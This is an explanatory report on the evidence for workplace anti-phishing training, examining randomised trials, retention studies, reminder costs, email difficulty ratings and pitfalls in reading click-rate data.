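If all 1,000 people get the exercise, only the 200 careful readers finish it, and 15% of them fail the next test. Of the other 800, 143 fail, or 17.9%, which gives an odds ratio of 0.81. If all 1,000 get the static page instead, 300 finish it and 54 of those fail, or 18%, compared with 17% of the 700 who close the page. The odds ratio is then 1.07. These odds ratios almost exactly match the two results from San Diego, even though the training in this example has no effect.

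The example assumes that people who press the button are worse at spotting phishing than people who close the page. This is a plausible guess, since someone who clicks to make things go away may treat links in emails similarly. The static result therefore neither rules out self-selection nor shows that it is the true explanation.

For the training pages rewritten around the email that had fooled the employee, completion rates were nearly equal, at 24.2% for the static format and 23.5% for the interactive one. If the interactive format still did better for these pages, self-selection would be a less plausible explanation, because about the same share of people finished each version. Ho and colleagues combined the general and rewritten pages in their analysis, so the published figures don't show whether it did.

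Completing more exercises did not clearly reduce failures further. Each additional exercise was associated with an odds ratio of 0.934 for failure, but the confidence interval includes 1, and extra time spent on the exercises made no measurable difference. For static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failure. The pages themselves probably did not cause an increase that large. Employees could complete several sessions only by failing several tests, and the model's adjustment for earlier failures may not fully account for this. If so, self-selection distorts the static results as well, which makes them a poor standard for judging the exercise.

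Comparing everyone who was offered the exercise with everyone who was offered a static page avoids the problem, because people were assigned to the two groups at random. The groups' average failure rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. But this is also weak evidence about whether the exercise works. So few people finished it that even a real benefit of the size reported would lower the whole group's failure rate by only about 0.2 points, and the trial was too small to detect that.

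An employer could measure the effect of training by assigning staff at random to two groups, giving one group paid time and a firm instruction to finish the exercise, and then comparing everybody in both groups, whether or not they finished it. Until someone does this, the 0.809 is promising but should not go into a business case as the effect of training.

### Trials that found no benefit

Caputo and colleagues ran their trial in 2011 with 1,359 employees of an organisation based in Washington, DC. Employees in four groups saw a training page if they clicked the link in a test phishing email, and each group had a different page. Each page stressed either the harm the employee had risked or the harm that good habits avoid, and focused on either the employee's own interests or those of coworkers. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only a notice that the email was a phishing test.

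In the first round, 60% of all participants clicked on a message about their timecards. In the second round, three months later, 32% clicked on a link to a supposed newspaper article. Among the people who had clicked in the first round, 34% of the trained employees and 36% of the controls clicked again. Without a control group, an organisation could have credited training with nearly halving its failure rate. Caputo and colleagues suggest that the second email was easier to spot because it seemed to come from outside the organisation.

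That comparison had only 173 controls, so the result is compatible with anything from a benefit of about ten points to a harm of about five. The controls also knew that they had been caught, so the comparison tests teaching against a bare notice, which may itself have much of the effect of a lesson.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance and transport for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, were sent to a voluntary training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment. The other half got no training page.

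The trained half did worse than the untrained half. They clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155. Dangerous actions followed about 4.6% of the emails sent to the trained half and 3.7% of those sent to the untrained half. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, and it appeared among people who failed more than once, as expected if the training page caused it.

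It is less clear why a training page would do harm. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some employees may have thought the page meant that a security system had just blocked a real attack, and so relaxed. This is a conjecture, because only 151 people completed the questionnaire and people who feel safe are not necessarily careless.

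The same trial also tested warning banners, which reduced clicks far more than any training in these trials. The company put a short banner on the simulated emails sent to one third of participants, a detailed banner on those sent to another third, and no banner on the rest. Employees who got no banner clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short banner and 1,289 for the detailed one, a reduction of about two thirds. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the company put these banners only on its own tests and employees may have learnt to associate them with tests.

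The trial has no result for the kind of email Joan received. The company had also planned to simulate chief-executive fraud, but cancelled the simulation because it confused staff.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested scheduled training instead of embedded training. At an American financial technology firm, 6,023 employees took a video course with a quiz, and 6,026 took the same course followed by interactive exercises. A control group of 462 received no training until the study ended. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Among trained employees, 10.5% failed the test and 9.7% reported the email, compared with 9.8% and 8.9% of the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could easily be due to chance.

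The paper's title overstates its evidence. Because the control group was small, the results are compatible with training that lowers the failure rate by about two percentage points, which would be slightly more than the reduction in San Diego. For regulatory reasons, the firm needed most employees to take the course, so Rozema and Davis had little choice about the size of the control group.

They also report that training seemed to help more, or harm less, on the hardest emails than on the easiest, by more than nine points. They call the overall pattern not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this striking if training made no difference.) With 462 controls spread over three levels of difficulty, the pattern could easily be a fluke, but someone should test it again because skilled criminals send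 hard emails.

### Teaching or reminding

The San Diego trial found a small benefit from embedded training, and the 15-month trial found a small harm. One possible explanation is that the benefit comes from the reminder, which works only if the next email comes soon. Employees in San Diego got an email every month, while those in the 15-month trial got eight in total.

In their later, six-week trial, Lain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reminder from that of the lesson. They assigned 4,554 employees of a Swiss company to nine groups and sent each person three simulated phishing emails. After entering a password on the fake site, some employees went straight to a training page and some received a link to it the next morning. Others got no lesson but received an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training, while the control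 group received no follow-up.

The table gives results for employees who failed at least once.

| Group | Employees who failed at least once | Clicked in two tests | Clicked in all three | Entered details in two tests | Entered details in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 127 | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate training page | 151 | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email, no lesson | 136 | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

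The training page made no significant difference to repeated clicking, but it reduced the number of people who entered their passwords again. Most of that reduction comes from people who failed all three tests, about ten in the control group and one in the training group. The warning email reduced clicks more than the training page did, and reduced password entry by about as much.

Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people of the threat, and that its content adds little. The evidence fits this, but the warning email also threatened a consequence and notified the recipient's boss. Some of its effect may have come from embarrassment, and we can't tell how much because no group received a neutral reminder for comparison.

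Several popular improvements also failed to help. Training people on the spot worked about as well as training them the next morning, which casts doubt on the idea that people learn best straight after a mistake. Promising a box of chocolates didn't increase reporting. Compulsory training for employees who had failed twice was no better than voluntary training or none. That result is weak evidence about compulsory training in general, because it comes from roughly 20 people who each had at most one test left in which to improve.

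### The evidence in favour

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging figures for compulsory training. The researchers followed more than 1,300 employees in 20 companies for a year and sent them over 13,000 simulated phishing emails. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

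There was no untrained control group. The emails changed from month to month, staff joined and left, and the summer figures include a long holiday. The training may well have helped, but clicks in Caputo and colleagues' trial fell by nearly as much between two rounds, and training contributed hardly anything to that fall.

Tóth and colleagues also found that about 70% of employees who failed once didn't fail again. This doesn't show that employees who received feedback were 70% less likely to repeat their mistake, as they write, because most people who fail once don't fail again even if nobody teaches them anything. If each of ten emails caught a random 5.1% of staff, the average failure rate in this study, 78% of the people caught would be caught only once. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked at all clicked in only one test, and half of the participants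 had no training page.

Hillman and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 employees of a financial institution. According to Ho and colleagues, failure rates in this study also fell over successive tests, but it too lacked a true control group.

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Embedded Phishing Exercises* (Siadati, Palka and colleagues, 2017) covered 19,180 participants and 115,080 test emails. The researchers had no randomised control group either, but they tried to correct for known sources of bias, which makes their study more informative than a plain before-and-after comparison. Such a correction can account only for differences the researchers measured, such as which lure each person received. Ho and colleagues summarise the result as an apparent improvement in spotting persuasive emails.

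*Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques* (Jensen and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence from a study with a control group that training can work. It compared ordinary training, which teaches rules for spotting phishing, with mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about what they are being asked to do. A third group got no training. The mindfulness group did best in a test ten days later. This fits the interviews in which employees knew the rules but weren't paying attention. Mindfulness training might also be useful for phone calls, since it doesn't depend on inspecting a link. But this is one trial with a short follow-up, and nobody has repeated it on the scale of the San Diego study.

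Training may increase reporting more than it reduces clicking. Gamisch and Pöhn (2023), in *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company*, randomly divided the staff of a small IT firm into three groups of about 28. One group received a circular email, one also took a quiz and one attended an online seminar. In the next phishing test, the reporting rates were 11%, 21% and 36%. These rates represent only three, six and ten people, so a few individuals could have changed the result. There was no untrained group, but the comparison between the circular and the seminar is fair. A live seminar is also harder to leave after ten seconds than a web page.

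Reports can be valuable even if training doesn't increase them. In the 15-month trial, the company gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour, and employees kept reporting throughout the study. In the last five months, their reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Software sorted most of the reports, so IT staff had to check only about 1.5 reports a day by hand.

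Even without a control group, this finding shows that reports arrive quickly and that the workload is bearable, but not how many of the campaigns the company would have caught anyway. It also depends on criminals sending similar emails to many people, because nobody else can report an email sent only to a single employee.

The table shows which studies had a control group.

| Study | People tested | Untrained control group | Result |
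|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Yes; saw an error page | Failure rate 1.7 points lower with training |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | 14,733 | Yes | Dangerous actions about 1 point higher with training |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Yes, but only 462 people | No clear difference |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | 4,554 | Yes | Less password entry, no clear change in clicks |
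| Caputo and colleagues | 1,359 | Partly; controls knew they had failed | No clear difference |
| Jensen and colleagues | One trial, tested after ten days | Yes | Mindfulness training did best |
| Siadati and colleagues | 19,180 | No; statistical correction instead | Apparent improvement |
| Hillman and colleagues | About 5,000 | No | Failure rate fell over time |
| Tóth and colleagues | Over 1,300 | No | Failure rate fell by half |
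| Gamisch and Pöhn | 83 | No; compared types of training | More reports after a seminar |

Most of the large improvements come from studies without a control group. In the workplace trials with the most participants, training changed the measured rate of clicks or dangerous actions by no more than about two percentage points, up or down. This is good evidence that the usual annual course or pop-up page does little, but weaker evidence against training that people actually attend, because hardly anyone has tested that properly.

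### A checklist for claims that training works

A training supplier, or an organisation's own security team, should be able to answer these questions about any success it reports.

1. Did chance decide who went untrained, and did both groups get the same emails at the same time?

2. What did untrained people see when they clicked? If they saw a notice or received a warning, the trial shows only what the lesson added to a reminder.

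3. Does the result include everyone assigned to the training? A figure for people who finished it partly reflects the kind of person who finishes things.

4. If the claim is that most people who failed once never failed again, what was the figure for untrained people?

5. What were the two failure rates? A fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 30% to 15% both count as "half", but the second prevents 15 times as many clicks.

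6. How many people were in the smallest group, and what is the confidence interval? A small control group can hide a modest benefit, and in a small trained group a handful of people can create an impressive one.

7. What did the trial count? Training can change password entry without changing clicks.

8. How many emails did each person receive, and over what period? One email within three months of a course is a narrow test of a habit that has to last all year.

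9. Are these the final results? Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster on an earlier sample of about 4,000 people, announced that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% compared with the control group. In the full data the increase was about 11% and not statistically significant.

10. Did anyone test a cheaper alternative? If a warning banner or a short reminder email does as well, the employer can spend the training budget, and the employees' time, on checking payments.

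## Judging how long training effects last

Joan took her security course in March. The course could help her with a call from the false lawyer in November only if some of its effect had lasted eight months. Retention is how much of a training effect is still measurable after a stated time, and published estimates vary a lot. Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* summarises earlier research as showing that employees typically forget anti-phishing training after one to six months. If so, staff trained once a year would be effectively untrained for at least half the year.

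### How to measure retention

A retention study needs at least three tests: one before the training, one straight after it and one later. Without the middle test, a poor result at six months could mean that people forgot the material or that they never learned it. An untrained control group should take the same tests on the same days.

Suppose staff spot 60% of phishing emails before a course, 80% straight after it and 70% six months later, while an untrained group goes from 60% to 64% and stays there. The course itself added 16 points at first and six points after six months, so about 38% of its effect lasted. Without the untrained group, half of the effect would seem to have lasted.

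Each test also needs fresh questions of similar difficulty. In *Knowledge Expiration in Security Awareness Training*, Zhang (2018) gave American university students a 20-question quiz a week before a security lesson and again straight after it. Average scores rose from 12.5 to between 14 and 15. Three classes then took a slightly different quiz after 15, 30 or 45 days, and their scores fell to about 13. Zhang concludes that the benefit disappears within a month.

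The change of questions may explain much of that fall. Students had already seen the questions when they took the second quiz, but not when they took the third, so some of the rise and fall could have happened without any lesson. No untrained class took the quizzes, so we can't tell how much. The timing doesn't look much like forgetting either, because students kept more of their gain after longer delays (14% after 15 days, 17% after 30 and 23% after 45).

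Reusing the same questions every time makes retention look better than it is. In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues showed German students the same email screenshots before an online course, straight after it and five months later. The students caught 63% of the phishing emails, then 90%, then 85%. By the last test they had seen every screenshot twice, which Berens and colleagues acknowledge may have helped. Even so, their success at spotting small changes to a web address, such as "arnazon" for "amazon", rose from 46% to 71% and then fell to 42%.

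Dropouts can distort the curve just as badly. Suppose a course raises the scores of 100 employees by 20 points. Six months later the 50 keenest have kept the whole gain and the other 50 have lost it, so the true average gain is 10 points. If 40 of the keen employees return for the last test but only 10 of the others do, the measured average gain is 16 points.

Both student studies lost many participants. Berens and colleagues started with 46 students and could analyse only 16. Zhang's 45-day class shrank from roughly 150 to 74. Those who remained scored significantly above their starting level, perhaps because students who attend at the end of term are more motivated. Later papers cite Zhang's study for opposite conclusions. Ho and colleagues cite it as evidence that the benefit disappears after a month, while Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness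 and education over time*, list it among studies in which the benefit lasted.

### A fading curve from one German office

Reinheimer and colleagues avoided repeated questions and most of the dropout problem by testing different people each time. Employees of a German state surveying office attended a compulsory three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Separate groups of 34 to 72 employees judged 20 email screenshots, half of them phishing, either before the tutorial or at a set time after it.

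The score was sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well someone tells phishing from genuine emails:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of phishing emails the person flags, F is the share of genuine emails they wrongly flag, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a score of zero. Reinheimer and colleagues excluded four participants who flagged every email. Counting only the phishing emails caught would have given those participants full marks.

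The last column of the table shows each average as the share of emails that someone equally good with both kinds would judge correctly.

| Time of test | Sensitivity | Gain since before the tutorial | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 1.11 | – | 71% |
| Straight after | 2.13 | 1.02 | 86% |
| 4 months | 1.60 | 0.49 | 79% |
| 6 months | 1.45 | 0.34 | 77% |
| 8 months | 1.39 | 0.28 | 76% |
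| 12 months, no reminder | 1.55 | 0.44 | 78% |

The gain was statistically significant at four months (p = 0.034) but not at six (p = 0.123). Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the effect had worn off by six months, but the figures don't quite show that. The six-month group still had a third of the original gain, and with only 37 people, the true gain could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.8. The drop between four and six months is only 0.15, which could easily be chance.

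The 12-month group scored higher than the groups tested at six and eight months, although it had received no reminder. People rarely remember more of a course as time passes, so the rise probably shows how much chance affects each point on the curve. The baseline may also be unrepresentative, because the employees tested before and straight after the tutorial came from later sessions for people who had missed the main ones in October. The best estimate is that about half of the gain had gone by four months, but the curve is too uncertain after that to tell when the rest went.

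### Knowledge and behaviour may fade at different speeds

All these tests asked people to look for phishing, which employees are not usually doing as they work through an inbox. Their vigilance could fade within days while their knowledge lasts for months. Or they may keep checking web addresses out of habit long after forgetting why it matters.

Zhang measured behaviour in a separate experiment. Students had a five-minute training session once or twice a week for six weeks, and received a simulated phishing email a week after the last session. About 10% of the trained students fell for it, compared with 20% of an untrained group. A one-week follow-up gives little evidence about how long the effect lasts, and the result can't be compared directly with Zhang's quiz scores, which came from different students and different training.

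A trial at Carnegie Mellon University also had a control group and followed clicks for longer. *Results from "Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft"* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009) reports on 515 students and staff who received seven simulated phishing emails over 28 days. People in the training groups who clicked saw a short illustrated lesson. On the first day, 52% of the control group and 48% of the training groups clicked. On day 28, 44% of the control group and 25% of the training groups clicked.

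This effect is much larger than the 1.7 points at San Diego, and it lasted at least until the study ended at 28 days. But the participants had volunteered, and many were students, who clicked more than staff before training. The 25% also includes a group that could receive a second lesson on day 14, so some participants had their last lesson only two weeks before the study ended.

Year-long company programmes usually keep training people throughout, so their results don't show how long the effects of any one lesson last. In the study by Tóth and colleagues, for example, the failure rate fell while compulsory training continued. New staff also joined in two main waves, in May and around the end of summer, so a rise in failures in September could come from newcomers rather than forgetting. A company can check by plotting the results of its longer-serving staff separately.

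### The flat line at San Diego

UC San Diego Health's training schedule makes it possible to study how trained behaviour fades in a normal workforce. Besides the embedded training, every employee had to take an annual online course. Renewal dates depended on when people had joined, so each month's simulated phishing email reached some employees who had just finished the course and others who had taken it almost a year earlier. On average, about 16% of employees were overdue to renew it.

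Ho and colleagues used the same kind of statistical model as for the embedded training to test whether the chance of clicking changed with the time since a person's last course. The odds ratio was 0.998 for each additional 30 days (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000, P = 0.06). If the course worked and its effect faded, people would click more as time passed, so the ratio should be above 1. The estimate is very slightly below 1. Over 12 months it compounds to 0.976, which would lower a click rate of 12% to 11.7%, practically no change.

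A flat line could mean that the course has no effect or that its effect is permanent. Suppose 12% of employees click however long ago they took the course. If untrained employees would click at the same rate, the course does nothing, but if 20% of them would click, it prevents eight clicks per 100 emails throughout the year. The San Diego data can't show which is the case, because everyone in the analysis had been assigned the course.

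A benefit that lasted only a few days would also be hard to see, because the most recently trained group spans 30 days. The monthly phishing tests may instead have kept everyone equally alert, whenever they took the course. New employees take the course soon after joining, so if they click more than other staff, recent training will look less useful than it is.

Ho and colleagues infer that the course gives no significant protection. They reason that quiz scores fade within months, so a real effect on clicks should have faded visibly too. This is sensible but assumes that behaviour fades as knowledge does. The trial by Rozema and Davis supports their conclusion more directly, because it had an untrained group and found no clear difference within three months of a course. A course with little effect therefore explains the flat line better than one with a permanent effect.

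An employer could test how long the effects of a training course last by giving the course to a random half of its new staff on arrival and to the rest six months later, if its regulator allows the delay. Both halves would get the same simulated emails. A difference between them in the first month would show that the course works, and the difference in the fifth month would show how much of the effect remains.

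### What reminders add

At six months, Reinheimer and colleagues gave some employees one of four reminders and tested them straight away. The full text, the video and the interactive exercise took most people seven to ten minutes, and a shorter text took about three. Average sensitivity ranged from 1.56 for the short text to 1.80 for the video, compared with 1.45 without a reminder and 2.13 straight after the original tutorial. The reminders seem to have restored part of the sensitivity people had lost, but with 31 to 43 people in each group, even the video's advantage could be due to chance.

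Six months later, the video group scored 1.77 and the interactive group 1.96. The paper recommends these two formats because both groups scored significantly higher than before the tutorial. But most of that gain could come from the tutorial, since employees who had the tutorial and no reminder scored 1.43 or 1.55 at 12 months, depending on whether they had already taken the test at six months. The video group had only 17 people and the interactive group 12, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for their remaining advantage. The full-text group scored about the same (1.93), so these results give little reason to pay for a video.

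The Carnegie Mellon study has better evidence that repetition affects behaviour. Among people who clicked on both day 0 and day 14, those given a second lesson on day 14 clicked less on days 16 and 21 than those given only the first, and were less likely to hand over information on day 28. The comparison is fair because both groups had the same treatment until the second click. But in Zhang's experiment, students trained twice a week did no better than those trained once a week.

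Reminders take much less staff time than courses. Giving all 2,200 employees of the German office a three-hour tutorial takes 6,600 working hours, while an eight-minute reminder takes about 290. But reminders may have drawbacks. Ho and colleagues cite research linking phishing exercises to stress, and too many warnings to fatigue. Reminders could also make people distrust genuine messages, although Blair and colleagues found no significant drop in clicks on real university emails after one or two lessons.

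### Choosing an interval

Reinheimer and colleagues sent reminders once the gain from training was no longer statistically significant. This rule makes the reminder date depend on the size of the study. With twice as many participants, the same six-month score would probably have been significant, and the office would have waited longer even though its staff had forgotten just as much. Berens and colleagues recommend a reminder at around six months because their students still did well at five months, but that result is weak evidence for choosing a date because it came from 16 students who had seen the screenshots before.

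It is better to compare the cost of each reminder with what it is likely to prevent. In the German data, the gain fell from 1.02 to 0.49 in four months, so it halved about every 3.8 months. At that rate, it would be 0.34 at six months, the same as the measured value, and 0.24 at eight months, close to the measured 0.28. But it would be 0.11 at 12 months, far below the measured 0.44, so this rate is only a rough guide for the later months.

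Suppose each of the pump company's 600 employees receives one convincing phishing email a month, or 7,200 a year in total. The annual course lowers the click rate from 12% to 10% at first. This effect halves every 3.8 months, and an eight-minute reminder fully restores it.

| Schedule | Extra staff time per year | Average reduction in click rate | Clicks prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual course only | None | 0.8 points | 58 |
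| One reminder, at six months | 80 hours | 1.2 points | 88 |
| A reminder every three months | 240 hours | 1.5 points | 111 |

The six-month reminder prevents 30 clicks for 80 hours of work, or 2.7 hours per click. Moving to quarterly reminders prevents another 23 clicks for another 160 hours, or seven hours per click. On these figures, the six-month reminder is probably worthwhile, and the quarterly ones are worthwhile only if a click is expensive.

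The German reminders restored only about half to two thirds of the original gain. If the company's reminder brings the effect back to 60% of its starting level, it prevents 12 clicks instead of 30, and preventing each one takes nearly seven hours. If the course never changed what people click on, as the San Diego line may well mean, a reminder has nothing to restore. The company should therefore find out whether its course works before deciding how often to repeat it.

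## Reading phishing test results without being misled

The pump company's phishing platform already charts the click rate from one test to the next. Besides training, the click rate depends on the email, the mail filter and how the rate is calculated, and any of these three can change it more than training usually does. A falling click rate therefore doesn't necessarily show that the company's course works.

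### Some emails are much harder to spot

At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues found that 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about a suspended Outlook account and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. The gap was about as wide in the control group, which had no embedded training. An organisation that sent the vacation email in spring and the Outlook email in autumn would therefore record a 94% fall in its click rate even if nobody had learnt anything. An email's subject is also a poor guide to how many people will click on it, since only 7.6% clicked on a message about enrolling for benefits, which sounds much like the one about vacation.

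Click rates that vary widely from test to test are a sign that some test emails are harder to spot than others. Slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, show click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% in its research. A steady decline can have the same cause if whoever picks the emails gradually chooses ones that are easier to spot.

The best correction is to use both an easy email and a hard one in each test. Half the staff, chosen at random, get the easy email in spring and the hard one in autumn, and the other half get them in the opposite order.

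| Group | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Half A | Easy email: 5% click | Hard email: 18% click |
| Half B | Hard email: 20% click | Easy email: 4% click |

Half A's results alone suggest that clicking more than tripled, and half B's alone suggest that it fell by four fifths. Comparing each email's spring and autumn results shows that clicking fell from 5% to 4% on one email and from 20% to 18% on the other. Other things may have changed between spring and autumn, so the organisation would still need a control group to credit the training with this fall.

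An organisation that can't reuse emails can try to rate their difficulty in advance. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) proposed a way to do so, and the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) turned it into a step-by-step procedure. The rater first counts cues, such as spelling mistakes, a disguised sender address, a missing logo or pressure to act quickly. There are 23 kinds of cue, and each instance counts, so three spelling mistakes are three cues. More cues make a phishing email easier to spot.

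Next, the rater judges how well the story fits the recipients' work, which the scale calls premise alignment. The rater gives an even-numbered score from 0 to 8 on each of four questions: whether the email resembles a workplace process, whether it is relevant to the recipients' jobs, whether it fits current events, and whether people would worry about the consequences of not clicking. The rater adds these scores and subtracts a fifth score, also from 0 to 8, for any training or warnings the recipients have had. A total of 10 or less is a weak match, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

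| Cues in the email | Weak match | Medium match | Strong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| 9 to 14 | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| 15 or more | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Subtracting the training score makes it harder to evaluate training. Suppose an email about holidays has ten cues and scores 20 on the four questions. Before a training programme, the rater subtracts 2, leaving 18, so the email counts as very difficult. After the programme, the rater subtracts 8, leaving 12, so the same email counts as only moderately difficult. If clicks then fall, the company may attribute the drop to an easier email when the training caused it. For before-and-after comparisons, the rater should keep the training score fixed.

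Steves and colleagues tried the scale on only seven exercises. Rozema and Davis had far more data, and found that 7.0% of recipients clicked on emails rated easy, 8.7% on medium ones and 15.0% on hard ones. Difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked, so the rating is nearly useless for predicting what a particular employee will do. That figure is a poor measure of how well the scale compares emails, because it is bound to be small when nine people in ten don't click.

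A bigger problem with this result is that the ratings don't follow NIST's table. Two of the "hard" emails, both about software vulnerabilities, had 16 and 18 cues and a weak match, so they should count as least difficult. Two of the "easy" ones, a bounced-message notice and a request from the marketing department, had 13 and 14 cues and a strong match, so they should count as very difficult. Rozema and Davis write that they added the cue and alignment scores, but emails with a total of six appear in all three groups. Their security staff evidently had some ability to tell which emails would fool people, but it is unclear whether NIST's rules would have done as well.

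Rozema and Davis also question whether the scale will remain useful for emails written by AI, which rarely contain the traditional mistakes. When an email has few cues, the scale rates it as very difficult if it fits the recipients' work even moderately well, so it may stop distinguishing between the emails that matter most. For now, managers can use the scale to see that results from a holiday email and a fake fax aren't comparable, but it is too rough for calculating an adjusted click rate.

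### Only people who click get the lesson

Only employees who click on a simulated phishing email see embedded training, so comparing them with employees who haven't seen it means comparing two groups that already differed before the training.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to deal with this. It analyses 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large research university ran between June 2016 and February 2020. The 19,341 staff received an average of about ten emails each, and everyone who clicked saw a teaching page. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked.

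People who get the lesson are therefore about twice as likely to fail the next test, but that doesn't show that the lesson does harm. Some people are more likely to click in both tests, perhaps because they handle a lot of email from strangers.

Hydari and colleagues studied how much clicking on a test email and receiving the lesson that follows changes the chance of clicking on the next one. The estimate depends heavily on the method used to calculate it.

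| Method | Change in the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison, allowing for which email came next | +11.6 points |
| Correction for each person's recent history | +9.8 points |
| Correction for lasting differences between people | +1.4 points |
| Both corrections | +7.1 points |
| Comparing each person with their own average | −8.8 points (misleading) |

The correction for recent history works by weighting. Suppose 100 employees have clicked before and 40 of them click this time, while 100 have clean records and 10 of them click. People who have clicked before make up 80% of the clickers. The analyst counts each of those 40 as 0.625 of a person and each of the 10 as 2.5 people, so each set counts as 25 people. Similar weights even out the people who didn't click. After weighting, clickers and non-clickers have the same mix of histories, so a difference in how they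 respond to the next email can't come from that mix. The method corrects only for things the platform recorded, such as earlier clicks, earlier reports and the time since the last test.

The correction for lasting differences estimates each person's general tendency to click from their department, their job status, the kinds of email they received and whether they clicked on their first test. It also allows for a personal tendency that none of these explain. The model then estimates how much a recent click adds to that general tendency. On this estimate, 88% of the gap in the simple comparison comes from lasting differences between people.

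Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper limits of the true effect. The effect is probably nearer 1.4, because the 7.1-point estimate probably still includes some ordinary susceptibility. That estimate uses both corrections, but it leaves out the unexplained personal tendency because standard software can't combine it with the weights.

The figure of −8.8 is an artefact, not evidence that training works. Suppose someone clicks on exactly two emails out of ten, in random order. After a click, one of the other nine emails is also a click, so the chance that the next email is a click is 11%. After an email they ignored, two of the other nine are clicks, so the chance is 22%. Clicking appears to lower this person's chance of clicking on the next email by 11 percentage points, although their behaviour hasn't changed. The same thing happens whenever an analyst compares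 people with their own averages over a small number of tests.

None of these estimates shows whether the teaching page helped, because everyone who clicked was shown one. Without it, they might have done even worse. An organisation with no untrained group for comparison can still use its list of repeat clickers to decide who needs stronger technical protection, but the list isn't evidence that the training is failing or that those people are getting worse.

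The order of the emails also affects repeat-click rates. Hydari and colleagues recorded whether each email used authority, urgency, money, curiosity or internal matters to persuade people, and measured how much these tactics overlapped from one email to the next. A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 percentage points when the two shared no tactics, and by 11.1 points when their tactics were identical. The researchers suggest that people who fall for one kind of trick tend to repeat that mistake. But payroll staff, for example, may always click on emails about money, and the study's corrections for general susceptibility wouldn't remove a weakness for one subject. In either case, two similar emails in a row will produce more repeat clickers than two different ones, so repeat-click rates aren't comparable between years that used different sequences.

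The results on teaching page design are less useful than they look. After a page with none of the features that Hydari and colleagues coded, a click raised the chance of another by 6.2 percentage points. That fell to 1.3 points when the page dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts involved, and to 0.1 when it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email did slightly worse. But each campaign had only one page, and nobody assigned the pages at random. For example, pages about emotions appeared only with emails that played on curiosity. The analysis has 173,499 pairs of consecutive emails but only 17 campaigns, so a few unusual emails could explain the pattern. It would be easy to test page design properly by randomly showing one of two pages to people who click on the same email.

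### Clicks that no person made

Mail filters often open links to check them, and the phishing platform may record these visits as clicks. This happened in two early months of the San Diego trial, when an incorrect setting let Microsoft's scanner follow links in some test emails. Ho and colleagues removed all clicks from Microsoft's network addresses but kept any clicks the employee had also made.

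Suppose 6% of staff click and a filter opens the links in another 3% of emails. The platform reports a click rate of 9%. If the IT department then sets the filter to ignore test emails, the reported rate falls by a third, and the organisation wrongly credits its training.

Wrong settings can also lower the click rate. In two other months at San Diego, the filter quarantined nearly all the test emails for one group of untrained employees, so few of those employees received an email they could click on. Ho and colleagues excluded these groups. Including them would have made the untrained staff look more careful and the training less effective.

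Machine clicks tend to arrive within seconds of delivery and from data centre addresses. Another sign, which Gamisch and Pöhn noticed in a log, is a click recorded before the email was opened. A company can check for machine clicks by sending each test to a few mailboxes that nobody uses, since any click there must come from a machine.

### Emails that nobody opened

A click rate can be a share of the emails sent or of the emails opened. In *Phishing in an Academic Community (2018)*, an experiment on 1,350 university students, 741 clicked, which is 55% of those who were sent an email and 59% of those who opened one. The two rates are close because 92% of the students opened the email. In the university programme that Hydari and colleagues studied, people opened only about 35% of the emails for which the platform tracked opening, so the choice of denominator would have mattered much more.

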